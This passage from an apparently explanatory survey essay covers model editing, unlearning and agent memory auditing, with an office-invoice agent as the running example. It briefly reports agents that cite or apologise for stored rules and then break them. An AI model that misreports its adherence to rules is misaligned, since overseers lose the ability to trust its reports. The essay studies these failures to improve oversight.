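Researchers therefore also have the edited model write about the subject, and compare its vocabulary with reference texts that fit the new fact. Fang and colleagues report that AlphaEdit raised Llama 3's score on this consistency measure from 24.1 to 32.4. Suresh and Hariharan ran the released code and got 3.6 before editing and 3.4 afterwards. A difference in how the two programs calculate the score could explain the lower level, but wouldn't alone explain why the rise disappeared. They couldn't find the cause and report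 the discrepancy as an open issue. For now, the claim that AlphaEdit changes what models write, and not only which of two answers they prefer, has weaker support than the other results.

Even a successful edit can lead a model to invent details in free text. After ROME changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that he had worked with "a fellow physician" and was known for inventing the first vaccine. The edit affected text well beyond the original sentence, but the model made up a career to match it. In the same way, the office agent might correctly name Eli and then report that he approved the laptops in February.

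### Edits kept beside the weights

Some editing methods leave the original weights unchanged and store edits separately. According to the MEMIT paper, SERAC sends questions about edited facts through a different set of parameters, and its developers had shown this for up to 75 edits. GRACE and WISE also store edits separately. All such methods need a way to determine whether a question falls within the scope of an edit.

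*TASK Memory* (Zhao and Wu, 2026) combines this idea with an agent's notes. Each memory has a text note with a version and a source, a pair of vectors that influence whether the model uses the note, and a small weight change calculated much like a ROME edit. For each question, the system runs the model partway, measures how well the internal vectors match the memory's key, and loads the weight change only if the match is close enough. When a fact changes, the system retires the old note and its weight change together.

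Unlike a permanent edit, this design lets an overseer list all the edits, read what each one is for, and remove any of them exactly. In Zhao and Wu's own tests, the weight change improved answers to questions that combine several facts by 7.5 percentage points, but it made no real difference for single facts, where the improvement came from the text. A text note may therefore be enough for an agent that mostly looks up single facts, such as who approves an invoice.

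They also found that adding an edit to retrieved text can make models more likely to misapply a note to similar subjects, if nothing limits the edit's scope. They tested this with questions about such subjects that the models could answer correctly without the note. With the text alone, the models wrongly gave the note's answer up to 24% of the time. Adding an edit without limiting its scope raised that figure to as much as 49%.

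### Removing a fact

If Dana leaves the company and asks it to delete what its systems hold about her, editing the model to name Eli instead isn't enough. The edit changes the model's answer to a question about the supplier, but the model may still give the old answer to "What does Dana approve?" *Always-On Agents* describes deletion in agents' stores as "a retrieval edit, not an erasure", and that description also fits weight edits.

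Machine unlearning aims to make a model behave as if it had never been trained on the data in question. Asking the original question again is a weak test, because the model may have stopped giving an answer without having lost it. Stricter tests reword the question, search the intermediate layers for the answer, or briefly train the model on other material and then ask again. Each of these methods has recovered supposedly removed facts. Knowing where a fact is stored may not help to erase it either. Hase and colleagues included erasure in their experiments and found that tracing did not help them choose which layer to edit.

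Facts can also return without anyone trying to recover them. After 2,000 MEMIT edits to Llama 3, made in successive batches, the model ranked the original answer above the new one for about a third of the edited facts. Some of these edits may never have worked, and later edits may have undone others. Anyone who removes a fact should therefore test for it again after every further edit or round of training.

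With a side memory, the old fact is certain to remain, because the original weights haven't changed. Deleting the weight change about Eli would restore the old fact about Dana. The dependable way to remove a fact is to retrain the model without the data that contained it. Han and colleagues list retraining and repeated editing among the ways to remove obsolete parametric memory. The company could retrain the office agent by going back to the model from before February and repeating the training on emails, leaving out those about Dana. That is affordable for a small round of extra training, if the company kept the earlier copy and the emails. It is far more expensive if the fact comes from the model's original training.

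### Listing what the weights hold

An overseer could use a program to ask the edited model who approves each supplier's invoices, and within minutes find every supplier on the company's books for which the model names Dana. The program would still miss other information about her that nobody thought to ask about, such as "Dana approves hardware purchases", because the weights, unlike a graph, have no index of subjects or relations to search. MEMIT and AlphaEdit estimate what to protect from samples of text for the same reason.

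The answers are also hard to interpret. Meng and colleagues warn that language models guess plausible facts with no basis in evidence, so the answer "Dana" might reflect twenty emails or a guess from her job title. The wording of the question can also change the answer, so the overseer has to ask in several ways. The weights contain no record of where a fact came from or when the model learned it.

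Edits are easier to find than facts. ROME adds multiples of a single row vector to all the rows of a matrix, and *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) shows how to use this pattern to identify the edited layer and the relation that the edit changed. An auditor who has a copy of the earlier weights can subtract them from the current ones to recover the whole change. The auditor can then multiply that single vector by *C* to get the subject's key, up to a scaling factor, and compare it with the keys of likely names.

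A simpler approach is for whoever makes an edit to save it with a date, a reason and the two vectors that define it. Subtracting the product of those vectors later removes the edit exactly, although any edits made in between were calculated with it in place. For the office agent, such a log would record that somebody replaced Dana with Eli on 5 March, but not what else the model had learned about Dana from the emails.

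## Whether the agent acts on what its memory says

Reading a note in an agent's memory helps an overseer predict what the agent will do only if the note affects the agent's choices. If an office agent's memory contains the note "Eli approves the supplier's invoices", an overseer might expect the supplier's next invoice to go to Eli, but a language model may read the note and disregard it. A production rule takes part in the choice whenever its conditions are met.

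To find out whether it does, one has to test for causal use, by changing the note and running the same task again.

### Replacing memories with nonsense

*Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (2026) reports such tests on four agent designs and nine sets of tasks, including household chores, online shopping and competition mathematics. The conference abstract gives the number of language models as 13, but the body of the paper lists ten. Three of the designs, ExpeL, Dynamic Cheatsheet and G-Memory (a memory shared by several agents that work together), give the model both raw records of past tasks and condensed lessons. The fourth, ReasoningBank, gives it only lessons.

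The researchers altered the memories that the agent had retrieved for a task:

| Change | Raw records | Lessons |
|---|---|---|
| Emptied | Only the heading stays | Only the heading stays |
| Shuffled | The steps appear in random order | Not tested |
| Irrelevant | The records come from unrelated tasks | General remarks, such as "Art expresses human creativity and emotion" |
| Corrupted | Not tested | Error tags replace some of the words |
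| Filler | Not tested | Strings of symbols replace the text |

They also removed each kind of memory completely, heading included.

The clearest figures come from G-Memory with the large model Qwen3-235B on ALFWorld's 134 household tasks. The agents had two sets of raw records, one that people selected beforehand and one that the agents collected themselves.

| Change | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
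| None | 78.4% |
| Irrelevant records instead of the selected ones | 47.8% |
| The agents' own records emptied | 71.6% |
| Symbols instead of the lessons | 77.6% |

Replacing the lessons with symbols reduced the number of tasks the agents completed by one, while replacing the selected records reduced it by 41. Part of that larger drop may have come from irrelevant records misleading the agents, rather than from losing the selected ones.

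ExpeL and Dynamic Cheatsheet showed the same contrast with GPT-4o on most tasks. The researchers also ran ExpeL with six Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. The larger models completed more tasks, but altering their lessons still had little effect.

Raw records might make lessons redundant, so the researchers then tested ReasoningBank, which has no raw records. With Gemini 2.5 Flash on WebArena, removing the lessons lowered the success rate on all four types of website. Replacing the lessons with irrelevant remarks or symbols hardly lowered it, and sometimes raised it slightly.

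The agent did better with the lessons than with nothing in their place, but not clearly better than with the symbols. Some of the gain that Ouyang and colleagues reported for ReasoningBank with the same model and benchmark may therefore come from having a block of advice in the prompt, whatever it contains. The paper suggests that the presence or style of the text helps, but doesn't show how. If an overseer deletes a note and the agent then does worse, that doesn't prove the agent used the note's content.

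The corruption test is weaker than it sounds, because an agent that followed the lesson closely might do just as well with the corrupted version. In the paper's example, the tags replace only a few words, and the agent can still read the instruction to look up an exact name when search results conflict.

The tests also compare success rates, which can hide changes in behaviour. In the WebShop experiment described earlier, the agents' reliance on the bad workflow was much clearer from the fall in clicks than from the number of purchases.

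### Three proposed causes

The first cause the paper proposes is that many lessons are vague or don't fit the task. The researchers collected WebArena tasks in which an agent succeeded without lessons but failed with them. In one, the user wanted the names and prices of a shop's Anker chargers. The agent saw no Anker products in the search results, followed a lesson about missing results, and told the user there were no Anker chargers. Without lessons, it found Anker chargers priced from $8.99 to $59.99.

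On the shopping site, 79% of Qwen3-32B's failures happened because the lessons distracted it from its goal. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, that share was 45%, and in the rest, it relied on wrong assumptions about the page or drew conclusions without checking.

Some of these cases may be mislabelled. In one example, the agent without lessons supposedly found the correct refund for an order cancelled in 2022. But another transcript in the paper shows the order it reported with a date of May 2023.

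The second proposed cause is that the model gives lessons little weight while it processes the prompt. To estimate how much each part of the prompt influenced the output, the researchers used gradients. In the simplified form that they computed, the score for a part *s* is

$$\text{score}(s) = \frac{1}{|T_s|} \sum_{i \in T_s} \left\lVert \frac{\partial L}{\partial e_i} \right\rVert$$

Here *T* is the set of tokens in that part, *e* is the vector for one token, and *L* is the model's loss, which is low when the model assigns the output a high probability. A high score means that small changes to those tokens' vectors would affect the output a lot. In all the Qwen3 models tested, lessons scored low and raw records scored moderately, while the record of the current task scored highest in the later layers.

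The scores are weaker evidence than replacing the lessons, because the researchers computed them only for the last prompt before the agent's final action. A lesson could have determined the agent's plan at the first step, and its influence would then appear in that last prompt as part of the record of the current task.

The third proposed cause is that models often know enough to complete a task without using their memories. On two benchmarks that require combining facts from Wikipedia, even changes to the raw records made little difference to Qwen3-32B with ExpeL. On the first, it answered 62 of 100 questions correctly before any changes, and between 63 and 65 after each of the seven changes to its raw records or lessons. On the second, its score was 48 before the changes and between 43 and 47 after them.

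### How can ignored lessons do harm?

These results seem to contradict *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, in which models solved fewer puzzles as they kept rewriting their lessons. The lessons could only have caused that decline if the models were acting on them.

This is probably partly because good lessons were replaced with different kinds of text in the two papers. Symbols and remarks about art give a model nothing to follow, so it can fall back on its own ability, but the faulty puzzle lesson about frames was a specific plan that GPT-5.4 could follow. A model that ignores text it can't apply may therefore still follow a faulty lesson that it can apply.

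Whether agents use a lesson may also depend on what else is in their memory. On ALFWorld, good tips more than doubled the number of chores that Qwen3.5-27B completed, whereas G-Memory's agents did almost as well when symbols replaced their lessons. G-Memory's agents also had records of similar tasks, which may have contained the same information. *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* rejects the idea that raw records overshadow the lessons, but its only test of lessons without raw records was on WebArena.

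The models also differ. Most of those that followed faulty lessons were newer than GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and they may be more influenced by advice in the prompt. Neither paper tests this by comparing the older and newer models on the same tasks. The third proposed cause doesn't resolve the contradiction, because GPT-5.4 could solve the puzzles without any memory and the lessons still misled it.

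Lessons may help with some tasks and harm others, as the case of the Anker chargers suggests, and leave the overall score about the same, so the average result doesn't show that agents ignored them either. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, reports that experience gathered only from harmless tasks can make agents less safe in high-risk situations. This finding concerns experience in general, but it is further evidence that what agents store affects what they do.

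It is unclear why removing ReasoningBank's lessons does more harm than replacing them with symbols. A useful next experiment, which neither paper includes, would give one agent the same tasks with its original lessons, with symbols, and with plausible-looking lessons that contain a wrong instruction.

### When a note contradicts the weights

If the company has trained the office agent's model on its old emails, the weights make the model more likely to answer "Dana", while the note in the context window lists Eli. The model computes its answer from both the weights and the note, so it may give either name.

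Zhao and Wu measured how often models repeat an outdated answer from their weights when the prompt contains a correct note. They tested five open models with 8 to 27 billion parameters on two datasets of changed facts, asking each question first without the note and then with it. Among the questions a model first answered with the old fact, it gave the old answer again in 4.9% to 46.3% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. Llama 3.1 8B had the highest rate.

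In five of the ten combinations of model and dataset, models accepted the note significantly less often (by 15 to 29 percentage points) if they had given the old answer before. This suggests that the old fact in the weights was competing with the note, and that the models hadn't simply failed to understand it.

Leaving an outdated note in memory causes a similar problem. When the store held both versions of a fact, 53% of Qwen3-8B's answers about revised facts gave the old version. The office agent would have both versions in memory if someone added the note about Eli without removing an earlier one about Dana.

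These rates may be higher than they would be in office work. The false statements in CounterFact, one of the two datasets, contradict facts a model is likely to have learned in training, whereas a note that Eli approves invoices is unlikely to. The models were also fairly small, and they answered short questions rather than carrying out tasks.

#### Steering the model towards a note, or away from it

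One remedy is to push the model towards whatever is in its prompt. But that worsens the opposite mistake, described earlier, of applying a note to the wrong subject. On CounterFact, Qwen3-8B wrongly gave the note's answer to 39.2% of questions about similar subjects, and a general push towards the prompt raised this to 43.5%. (The figure of 24% given earlier covers only questions that the model could answer correctly without the note.)

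TASK Memory, Zhao and Wu's system, therefore trains two vectors for each note and adds one of them to the model's internal vector *h* at a particular layer:

$$h \leftarrow h + g\,v^+ + (1-g)\,v^-$$

The number *g* is 1 if the question matches the note's subject and 0 if it doesn't. Training adjusts *v*⁺ to make the note's answer more probable, and *v*⁻ to make the model answer as it would without the note. The model's weights stay fixed. For the office agent, *v*⁺ would apply when the supplier's invoice arrives, and *v*⁻ when an invoice arrives from a different supplier whose approver is still Dana.

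With these vectors, Qwen3-8B followed the note on 96.7% of reworded questions about its subject, up from 88.2%, and misapplied it in 7.5% of cases, down from 39.2%. Across all ten combinations, models returned to an old answer stored in their weights at most 1.5% of the time. The vectors don't appear to contain the facts, because they didn't help the model answer without the text of the note. An overseer can therefore still learn what the memory holds by reading the text, and has more reason to expect the agent to follow it.

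The benefit was much smaller for ordinary conversation, where the vectors raised accuracy on LoCoMo from 32.8% to 34.2%. The vectors also require access to the model's internals, and they would presumably make a false note more harmful because the model would be more likely to follow it.

Old vectors can also reduce accuracy. When both versions of a fact stayed active, each version's *v*⁺ pushed the model towards that version's answer, and Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on revised facts fell by 28.7 points. Retiring the old note together with its vectors reduced the share of outdated answers from 48.0% to zero. Qwen3-8B still gave outdated answers 10.0% of the time. The system relies on the agent's own model to detect when a new note replaces an old one, and Qwen3-8B missed 14% of real updates.

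### Choosing memories by their measured effect

Srivastava (2026), in *Causal Intervention-Based Memory Selection for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, proposes testing each memory before the agent uses it. The method, Causal Memory Intervention (CMI), starts with a search for candidate memories. For each one, the model answers the question without any memory, with that memory, and with an altered version of it. The program scores each answer from 0 to 1 and computes two differences:

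$$\text{Utility} = s_{\text{with}} - s_{\text{none}}, \qquad \text{Stability} = s_{\text{with}} - s_{\text{altered}}$$

CMI keeps a memory if its utility is above zero and its stability is at least zero. Srivastava describes the second condition as a check that a memory's benefit survives the alteration, but it rejects a memory only if the altered version works better than the original. For example, if the scores are 0.2 without the memory, 0.9 with it and 0.2 with the altered version, the alteration has removed the benefit, but the stability is 0.7 and the memory passes.

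Srivastava tested CMI on 87 questions about long conversations. Each question came with useful and irrelevant memories, and 54 also came with a misleading one. With CMI, GPT-4.1 answered 71 questions well enough to count as successes, compared with 68 using ordinary similarity search. The average scores were almost the same, at 0.846 and 0.839.

CMI selected none of the 54 misleading memories, while the reported rates imply that similarity search retrieved 53 of them. GPT-4.1 answered nearly as well with similarity search as with CMI, so it must have ignored most of the misleading memories it received, which shows that ignoring a memory can be the right thing to do. An auditor who found one of these memories in the retrieval log would have been wrong to assume that it had affected the answer.

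CMI used information that a working agent wouldn't have. It needed the correct answer to compute the scores, and it used the benchmark's labels to filter out harmful memories, as Srivastava acknowledges. The office agent doesn't know in advance who the right approver is. An overseer who only wants to measure causal use doesn't need to know this and can just check whether the agent's choice changes.

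Testing memories one at a time can also miss those that are useful only together. Suppose the office agent has the notes "Eli now holds the hardware budget" and "The budget holder approves hardware invoices". Neither note alone is enough to identify Eli as the approver, so CMI might reject both. The method also takes a lot of computation. With ten candidates, the model has to produce 21 trial answers before it gives the real one.

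### The agent's own account of what it used

For *MemoSync*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 developers who regularly work with coding agents. Seven had asked an agent to repeat what it remembered, to check that it had the right information. Eleven couldn't tell whether the agent had used, ignored or misapplied a particular memory. One described an agent that apologised for breaking a rule and then broke it again.

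Before the agent starts on a request, the MemoSync system shows the developer which memories it will supply and lets the developer add or remove some. While the agent works, it cites the memories it claims to be using. Afterwards, a separate branch of the conversation reviews the transcript and gives each supplied memory one of four verdicts: violated, shaped the result, not applicable, or no visible effect. MemoSync labels a verdict "self-reported" if it is based on the agent's citations and "audit-found" if it comes from the review.

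A worked example by Zhang and colleagues shows that an agent can cite a stored rule and still break it. A developer is adding payments to an online shop, and one rule requires the server to recalculate every total. The agent cites this rule while writing that it is reading the total from the customer's request, which the rule forbids. Later it breaks another rule, that prices are whole numbers of cents, by entering 12.5 instead of 1250 for a $12.50 charge. The review detects this violation from the transcript.

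The developer can then enforce the rule about cents. MemoSync includes an enforced memory in the agent's context for the next request, and only the developer can remove it. This prevents retrieval failures, but the model can still disregard the memory.

The review is better at detecting when the agent breaks a remembered rule than at establishing that the rule influenced it. The number 12.5 is evidence that the agent broke the rule. If the agent had written 1250, it might have been following the rule, or it might already have known that the payment service expects cents. You can't tell which from a single transcript, and this review also relies on a language model to read it.

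In one study, 132 participants each built two web applications using one of three systems: MemoSync, automatic memory, or a shared text file. The MemoSync group produced better applications than the other two groups, and their code more closely matched what they had wanted the agent to remember. The study compared whole systems, so it doesn't show how much the verdicts or the option to enforce a memory contributed.

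An overseer can use an intervention to answer the question that the transcript leaves open. They could make a copy of the office agent that can't send real emails and give it the supplier's next invoice 20 times with each of three notes. The first note names Eli, the second consists of symbols, and the third names Farah, an employee who has never approved anything. The results below are made up.

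| Note | Sent to Eli | Sent to Dana | Sent to Farah |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Eli approves the supplier's invoices" | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| Symbols | 3 | 17 | 0 |
| "Farah approves the supplier's invoices" | 1 | 2 | 17 |

The note about Eli raises his share of the invoices from 3 in 20 to 18 in 20, or 75 percentage points. The third row shows that the agent follows the name in the note, since it has no other reason to choose Farah. If Eli had received 18 invoices in all three rows, the agent would have been getting his name from somewhere else, such as the colleague's original message, and changing the note would not have redirected the invoices.

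## Carrying a correction to everything derived from it

On 5 March someone changes the office agent's memory so that Eli approves the supplier's invoices. The note "Dana approves hardware purchases" does not change, so the agent may still send the supplier's next laptop invoice to Dana.

Model edits have a similar weakness, since changing one fact in the weights may not change the conclusions that follow from it. But when a memory consists of separate items, a program can record which items depend on which, using methods researchers worked out in the 1970s.

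### Doyle's truth maintenance system

In 1979 Jon Doyle described a truth maintenance system, a program that runs beside a reasoning program and records why it holds each belief. A belief can have several justifications. Each one lists the beliefs it requires and, optionally, beliefs that must be absent. The system labels a belief "in" if at least one of its justifications holds, and "out" otherwise:

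$$\text{in}(n) = \bigvee_{J} \Big( \bigwedge_{a \in J^{+}} \text{in}(a) \;\wedge \bigwedge_{b \in J^{-}} \neg\,\text{in}(b) \Big)$$

Here *J* runs over the justifications of belief *n*, *J*⁺ contains the beliefs that must be in, and *J*⁻ contains those that must be out. The office agent's beliefs could look like this:

| Belief | Justification | Before 5 March | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eli has taken over the supplier's invoices | The message of 5 March | out | in |
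| Dana approves the supplier's invoices | The message of 12 January, unless someone has taken over | in | out |
| The supplier sells hardware | The supplier's catalogue | in | in |
| Dana approves hardware purchases | Dana approves the supplier's invoices, and the supplier sells hardware | in | out |
| Invoice 118 went to Dana | The log of sent emails | in | in |

When the message about Eli arrives, the belief that Dana approves the supplier's invoices loses its only justification and goes out. The note about hardware depends on that belief, so it goes out too. The record of invoice 118 depends only on the email log, so it stays in. Nobody has to search for the note or decide whether it is related to the correction.

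"Out" means the agent has no remaining reason for the belief, not that it believes the opposite. The system keeps the belief and its justifications, so if the message of 5 March turns out to be a mistake, retracting it restores both beliefs about Dana without any new reasoning.

The result depends on which justifications the system has recorded. Suppose Dana also approves hardware from a second supplier, and the agent recorded this as a separate justification for the note. The note would then stay in after 5 March and still cover the first supplier's laptops. The system would have followed its rules, but the agent was wrong to generalise from two suppliers to all hardware. Similarly, if the agent had counted invoice 118 as another example of Dana handling hardware, that justification would survive, even though the invoice only went to her by mistake.

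Johan de Kleer's 1986 variant labels each belief with the sets of assumptions it rests on. An auditor can then see what followed from the January message alone, which the agent still assumed was correct on 3 March, without changing the agent's current beliefs.

### Logic doesn't settle which belief to give up

The message of 5 March in the table identifies the wrong belief, but corrections are often less specific. Suppose the agent believes that the budget holder approves all hardware invoices and that Dana holds the budget. The purchasing department then tells it that Dana may not approve invoice 131, which is for a server. The agent must give up at least one of the two beliefs, but logic doesn't determine which. If Dana has lost the budget, many other invoices need a new approver. If the rule has changed, other budget holders may be affected as well.

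The theory of belief revision deals with such choices. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision*, it represents an agent's beliefs as a set of sentences and studies how adding or removing one affects the others. The dominant model, AGM, is named after the initials of Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson. Its belief sets contain everything that follows logically from their members, and its postulates state conditions that any rational change should meet. Several changes can meet these conditions, so a designer also needs to rank which beliefs to keep. For the office agent, a signed announcement from purchasing might rank above a remark in a chat, and both above the agent's own generalisations.

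After choosing a belief to give up, one still has to decide which of its implications to keep. "Dana approves all the supplier's invoices" implies both that she approves all of them except those for laptops and that she approves all those dated before 1 March. Only the belief about the date is worth keeping here, and choosing it requires knowledge of the office, because logic alone doesn't favor either one.

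### Why agents built on language models rarely have this

A rule system can record a justification each time it draws a conclusion, as MYCIN did in its history tree. But when a language model reads 200 records and writes one sentence, the output doesn't reliably show which records the sentence depended on.

*Always-On Agents*, the survey from June 2026, shows how little work addresses this problem. It coded 435 works by the stages of memory they deal with, and a work could count towards several stages. Retrieval appeared in 269, updating in 127, audit in 88, forgetting in 66 and any form of rollback in only 27. These are rough estimates, but the searches deliberately looked for work on governance and recovery, so the search method probably doesn't explain the shortage. Most of the work on updating treats it as a change to one item and rarely re-examines the summaries or skills derived from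 the old value. The survey also cites a benchmark by Jung and colleagues on which current systems scored 3% when an update had to reach dependent entries.

*Grounded Continuation* (2026) compares Mem0, A-MEM, Generative Agents and Zep using their published descriptions. It credits only Generative Agents with linking conclusions to their support, which seems to underrate Zep, since Zep links each fact to the message it came from. It credits none of the four with working out what else must be removed when someone withdraws a premise.

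Several designs from 2026 revive Doyle's idea. *PACMI* (2026) describes its design as a truth maintenance system over natural-language memory, and notes that a language model has to infer how new evidence affects old memories. *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (2026) recommends storing the source, version and reason behind each claim, and any checks that failed during earlier revisions. After a change, the agent would review everything that depends on the changed sources or on those failed checks, so that it doesn't overlook an interrupted repair.

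### Where the justifications would come from

A program could log everything the model had in its context window when it wrote a note. *MemShift* (2026) calls this the read set and finds that it only approximates what the note depends on. If the read set contains 14 approvals and 200 unrelated messages, a correction to any of the unrelated messages would put the note in doubt. The read set also leaves out anything the model drew from its weights, such as the fact that a laptop is hardware.

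Asking the model to name its sources gives a shorter list, but the list may be wrong. *Keep Your Receipts* (2026) argues that older research settled how to carry out retractions once the justifications are correct, and that the remaining problem is getting correct justifications. (Some related problems are hard even then. Finding the smallest deletion that removes a derived item is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.) The paper proposes testing each claimed source by re-derivation. If the model claims that the note rests on the January message, the test removes the message, has the same model reprocess the remaining records, and checks whether the note reappears. This is more informative than asking a second model whether the message supports the note, because the agent's own model will write the next version.

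#### What DerivAudit found in 400 notes

In *Memory Is a Derivation*, Liu and Zhao (2026) measured how often the sources cited for a note don't fully support it. They used their framework, DerivAudit, to judge 400 notes that memory systems had written about conversations from LoCoMo and HaluMem. They judged each note twice, once from the passages the system had cited and once with up to 12 earlier passages found by keyword search.

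A search of the rest of the conversation found the missing support for nearly 60% of the notes whose citations didn't fully support them, but 17% to 21% of all notes still lacked support. These figures imply that the citations fell short for roughly half of all notes. The percentages are approximate because language models made the initial judgments.

If a note's citations are incomplete, an overseer can't see everything that justifies it. For example, if the hardware note cites only the approval of 40 laptops but also depends on the January message, correcting that message won't affect the note.

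The unsupported notes could be plausible because each part of them was true. Liu and Zhao illustrate what a check has to cover with the note "The user moved to Boston because of the new job". The conversation might establish the move and the job but not that the job caused the move. The note about Dana and hardware has the same flaw.

The three language models that checked notes before they were stored let through between 59% and 89% of the unsupported ones. When Qwen3-30B checked every claim and relation against the wider history, its rate fell from 84.6% to 76.9%, but with only 78 unsupported notes, the drop could be chance. Lengthening the checklist with requirements that the researchers knew to be true could also make the models more likely to reject valid notes.

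### Withdrawing conclusions automatically with Tether

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*, tested what happens when a memory does record justifications. Their agent publishes software and must first check that each item passes verification. In one simulated history, a library that uses a cryptographically signed model passes in session 1. In session 23 the user mentions that the signing key has been revoked, and in session 29 asks the agent to publish the library. The agent's memory still has a record that the library passed, which was accurate when the agent wrote it.

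An item *v* passes at time *t* only if nothing is wrong with it and everything it rests on passes too:

$$\text{pass}_t(v) = \text{own}_t(v) \wedge \bigwedge_{u} \text{pass}_t(u)$$

Here *u* runs over the items that *v* rests on directly. With a memory of separate facts, the agent published 62% of the items that failed because of something they rested on. When the search returned the library's record but nothing about the key, the agent could not do better from memory alone, because the retrieved text would have been the same whether or not the key was still valid. In such cases, when it relied on memory without checking, it published 645 of 657 failing items.

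Wang and colleagues' system, Tether, adds a field to each verification record that lists the exact versions the result depends on. The model fills it in when it writes the record, while that information is still in view. Before the agent reads a record, ordinary code follows these links through the whole store. If any linked item has failed or has a newer version, the agent sees the result as unsettled and has to check again. With Tether, the agent published only 0.3% of the failing items and ran 37% fewer checks than an agent that verified everything.

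Other memory designs were less safe or saved fewer checks. With Mem0, the agent published 42% of such items. With A-MEM and Graphiti, it published about 9%, but mainly because it rechecked most items anyway. Discarding all stored results after any failure was as safe as Tether but took 32% more checks. With a memory of separate facts and eight times the context, the agent still published 25%.

The developers ran these tests themselves on simulated conversations. The tests suit the method because every item has a version number and a tool gives the true answer. The results also depend on recording what each item is based on. When the user stated this in one session and the item was verified in another, the agent published between 9.4% and 22.1% of the failing items.

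In the office, the designer could number each approver assignment and link the hardware note to version 1. Once version 2 named Eli, the note would count as unsettled and the agent would have to ask someone. But Tether has no equivalent of Doyle's alternative justifications, so it would withdraw the note even if another supplier's invoices independently supported it. The agent would then ask an unnecessary question, which usually does less harm than a wrong approval.

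#### When no link exists

Without a recorded link, a program has to infer which memories a new message affects. *TRACE* (2026) describes a two-step method in which a scanner proposes many pairs of old and new statements, and a verifier checks whether the older statement can still hold given the newer one. For example, a conversation about train travel doesn't invalidate an itinerary merely because both concern travel, but a change of destination can invalidate a recommendation made for the old destination. The scanner might pair the message about Eli with the hardware note, but only if it connects the supplier with hardware.

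Repairing a note is also less certain than withdrawing it. *MemShift* notes that software build systems, which rebuild whatever depends on a changed file, benefit from getting the same result every time. A language model that rewrites the hardware note from corrected records may produce a new generalisation with a different mistake. The repair can also take time, and *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* (2026) warns that a request arriving before it finishes may read a revised fact alongside an old summary. *Always-On Agents* cites a design that avoids this by withdrawing all dependent items first and restoring them only after checking them.

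### Deleting a fact and undoing its effects

Withdrawing the hardware note corrects the agent, but it would not be enough if Dana asked the company to delete her data. *Always-On Agents* requires a deletion to reach summaries, embeddings, cached prompts and every other record derived from the original. In the office, these might include the January message, a weekly summary that mentions Dana, the embeddings of both, a saved prompt, and copies that other agents have made. Some memory systems "forget" by gradually lowering the rank of old records, but those records stay in the store, and the right query can still return them.

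Justifications help here too, because someone can follow them from the January message to the hardware note. But they don't lead to a summary that doesn't cite the message, so a person or program should also search every store for Dana's name and for descriptions that identify her without it.

Undoing a decision raises further problems. *Always-On Agents* distinguishes three kinds of rollback, which its count of 27 works adds together:

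- **A stored fact.** The overseer restores an earlier version of the memory or retracts an item. This is the easiest kind.
- **A workflow.** By 5 March the agent may have asked Dana to approve invoice 118, set a reminder and entered an expected payment date. Someone has to work out a compensating step for each, such as withdrawing the request and sending it to Eli.
- **An outside effect.** If Dana approved the invoice and the bank paid it, no change to the agent's memory will bring the money back.

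Restoring an old memory can even create new effects outside the program. If an agent returns to a copy saved just before it ordered a payment, it no longer has a record of the order and may issue the order again in slightly different words, which the bank treats as a second payment. To prevent this, the program needs a separate record of outside actions that survives the rollback, so that the agent receives the recorded result of the first order instead of placing another. The survey found no work that reported how often recovery from corrupted memory succeeds or what resources it requires.

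### Append-only logs and version control

A program can restore an earlier memory only if a record of it was kept. An append-only log keeps that record because it accepts new entries but no changes to old ones. On 5 March the program would add an entry that replaces Dana with Eli, and an auditor could reconstruct the memory as it stood on 3 March by reading the log up to that date. Keeping two timelines for each link serves a similar purpose in a graph.

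A company can't honour a request to delete data held in an append-only log, and *Always-On Agents* found no general solution to this conflict. The company could keep messages outside the log and log only a fingerprint of each, a number computed from its text. It could then delete a message, and the fingerprint would remain as evidence that the message had existed. But anyone who guessed a short message could confirm the guess by computing its fingerprint and comparing it with the one in the log, so even the fingerprint may reveal too much.

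Git, a mature tool that programmers use to keep histories of text, saves each change as a commit with an author, a date and a link to the previous version. *GitOfThoughts* (Shekar, H S and Krishnan, 2026) uses Git to store an agent's reasoning and lessons. Each reasoning step the agent scores becomes a commit, and tags mark whether an attempt succeeded. A person can restore any earlier state, compare two versions line by line, or search the whole history for a word. In the office, such a search could find every commit that added or removed Dana's name, including in notes the agent has since deleted.

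Git can also merge the memories of two agents. In a demonstration, it flagged contradictory lessons as conflicts, whereas joining the two files kept both without warning. But Git finds conflicts by comparing text, so it wouldn't detect that a line about Eli contradicts a line about hardware in a different file. An ordinary commit links to the previous version, not to the evidence for its content, so version control records how the hardware note changed but not which facts it depends on.

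Shekar and colleagues also tested whether lessons from earlier problems make an agent more accurate on new ones. They compared git with a text file, a store of embeddings, a graph and no memory. On 500 mathematics problems, a small Qwen model answered 66.6% correctly without memory and 65.8% with git. The embedding store scored highest among the memory designs, at 68.2%, but its lead over no memory could be due to chance. Generating five answers and taking the most common one gave 70.0%. An early test with 40 questions had suggested a 15-point gain from git, but a repeat with 98 questions found a gain of only 1 point.

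Memory helped only when a stored problem was nearly identical to the new one, with a similarity of at least about 0.8. The model then seemed to copy the answer rather than apply the method. The tests mostly used small models on exam questions, so the result doesn't rule out the gains ReasoningBank reported on website tasks. The result also applies fairly well to the office agent, because invoices from the same supplier are nearly identical. Remembering them would help the agent, but it would probably copy an outdated approver just as readily.

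Git took about 15 milliseconds to save a lesson and 48 to search for one. No memory system was reliably more accurate than another, so the main reason to choose Git was its version history.

### What an audit record needs

A history of the memory doesn't establish what the agent did with it. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, list five things an audit has to determine. Applied to invoice 118, they are:

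| What the audit determines | What the record has to contain |
|---|---|
| The action | The email to Dana, with its full contents |
| The context | Earlier attempts, blocked steps and human approvals |
| Whether it followed policy | Every field that the policy refers to |
| Who was responsible | The chain from the person who gave the task to the tool that sent the email |
| Whether the evidence is reliable | Protection against later changes to the record |

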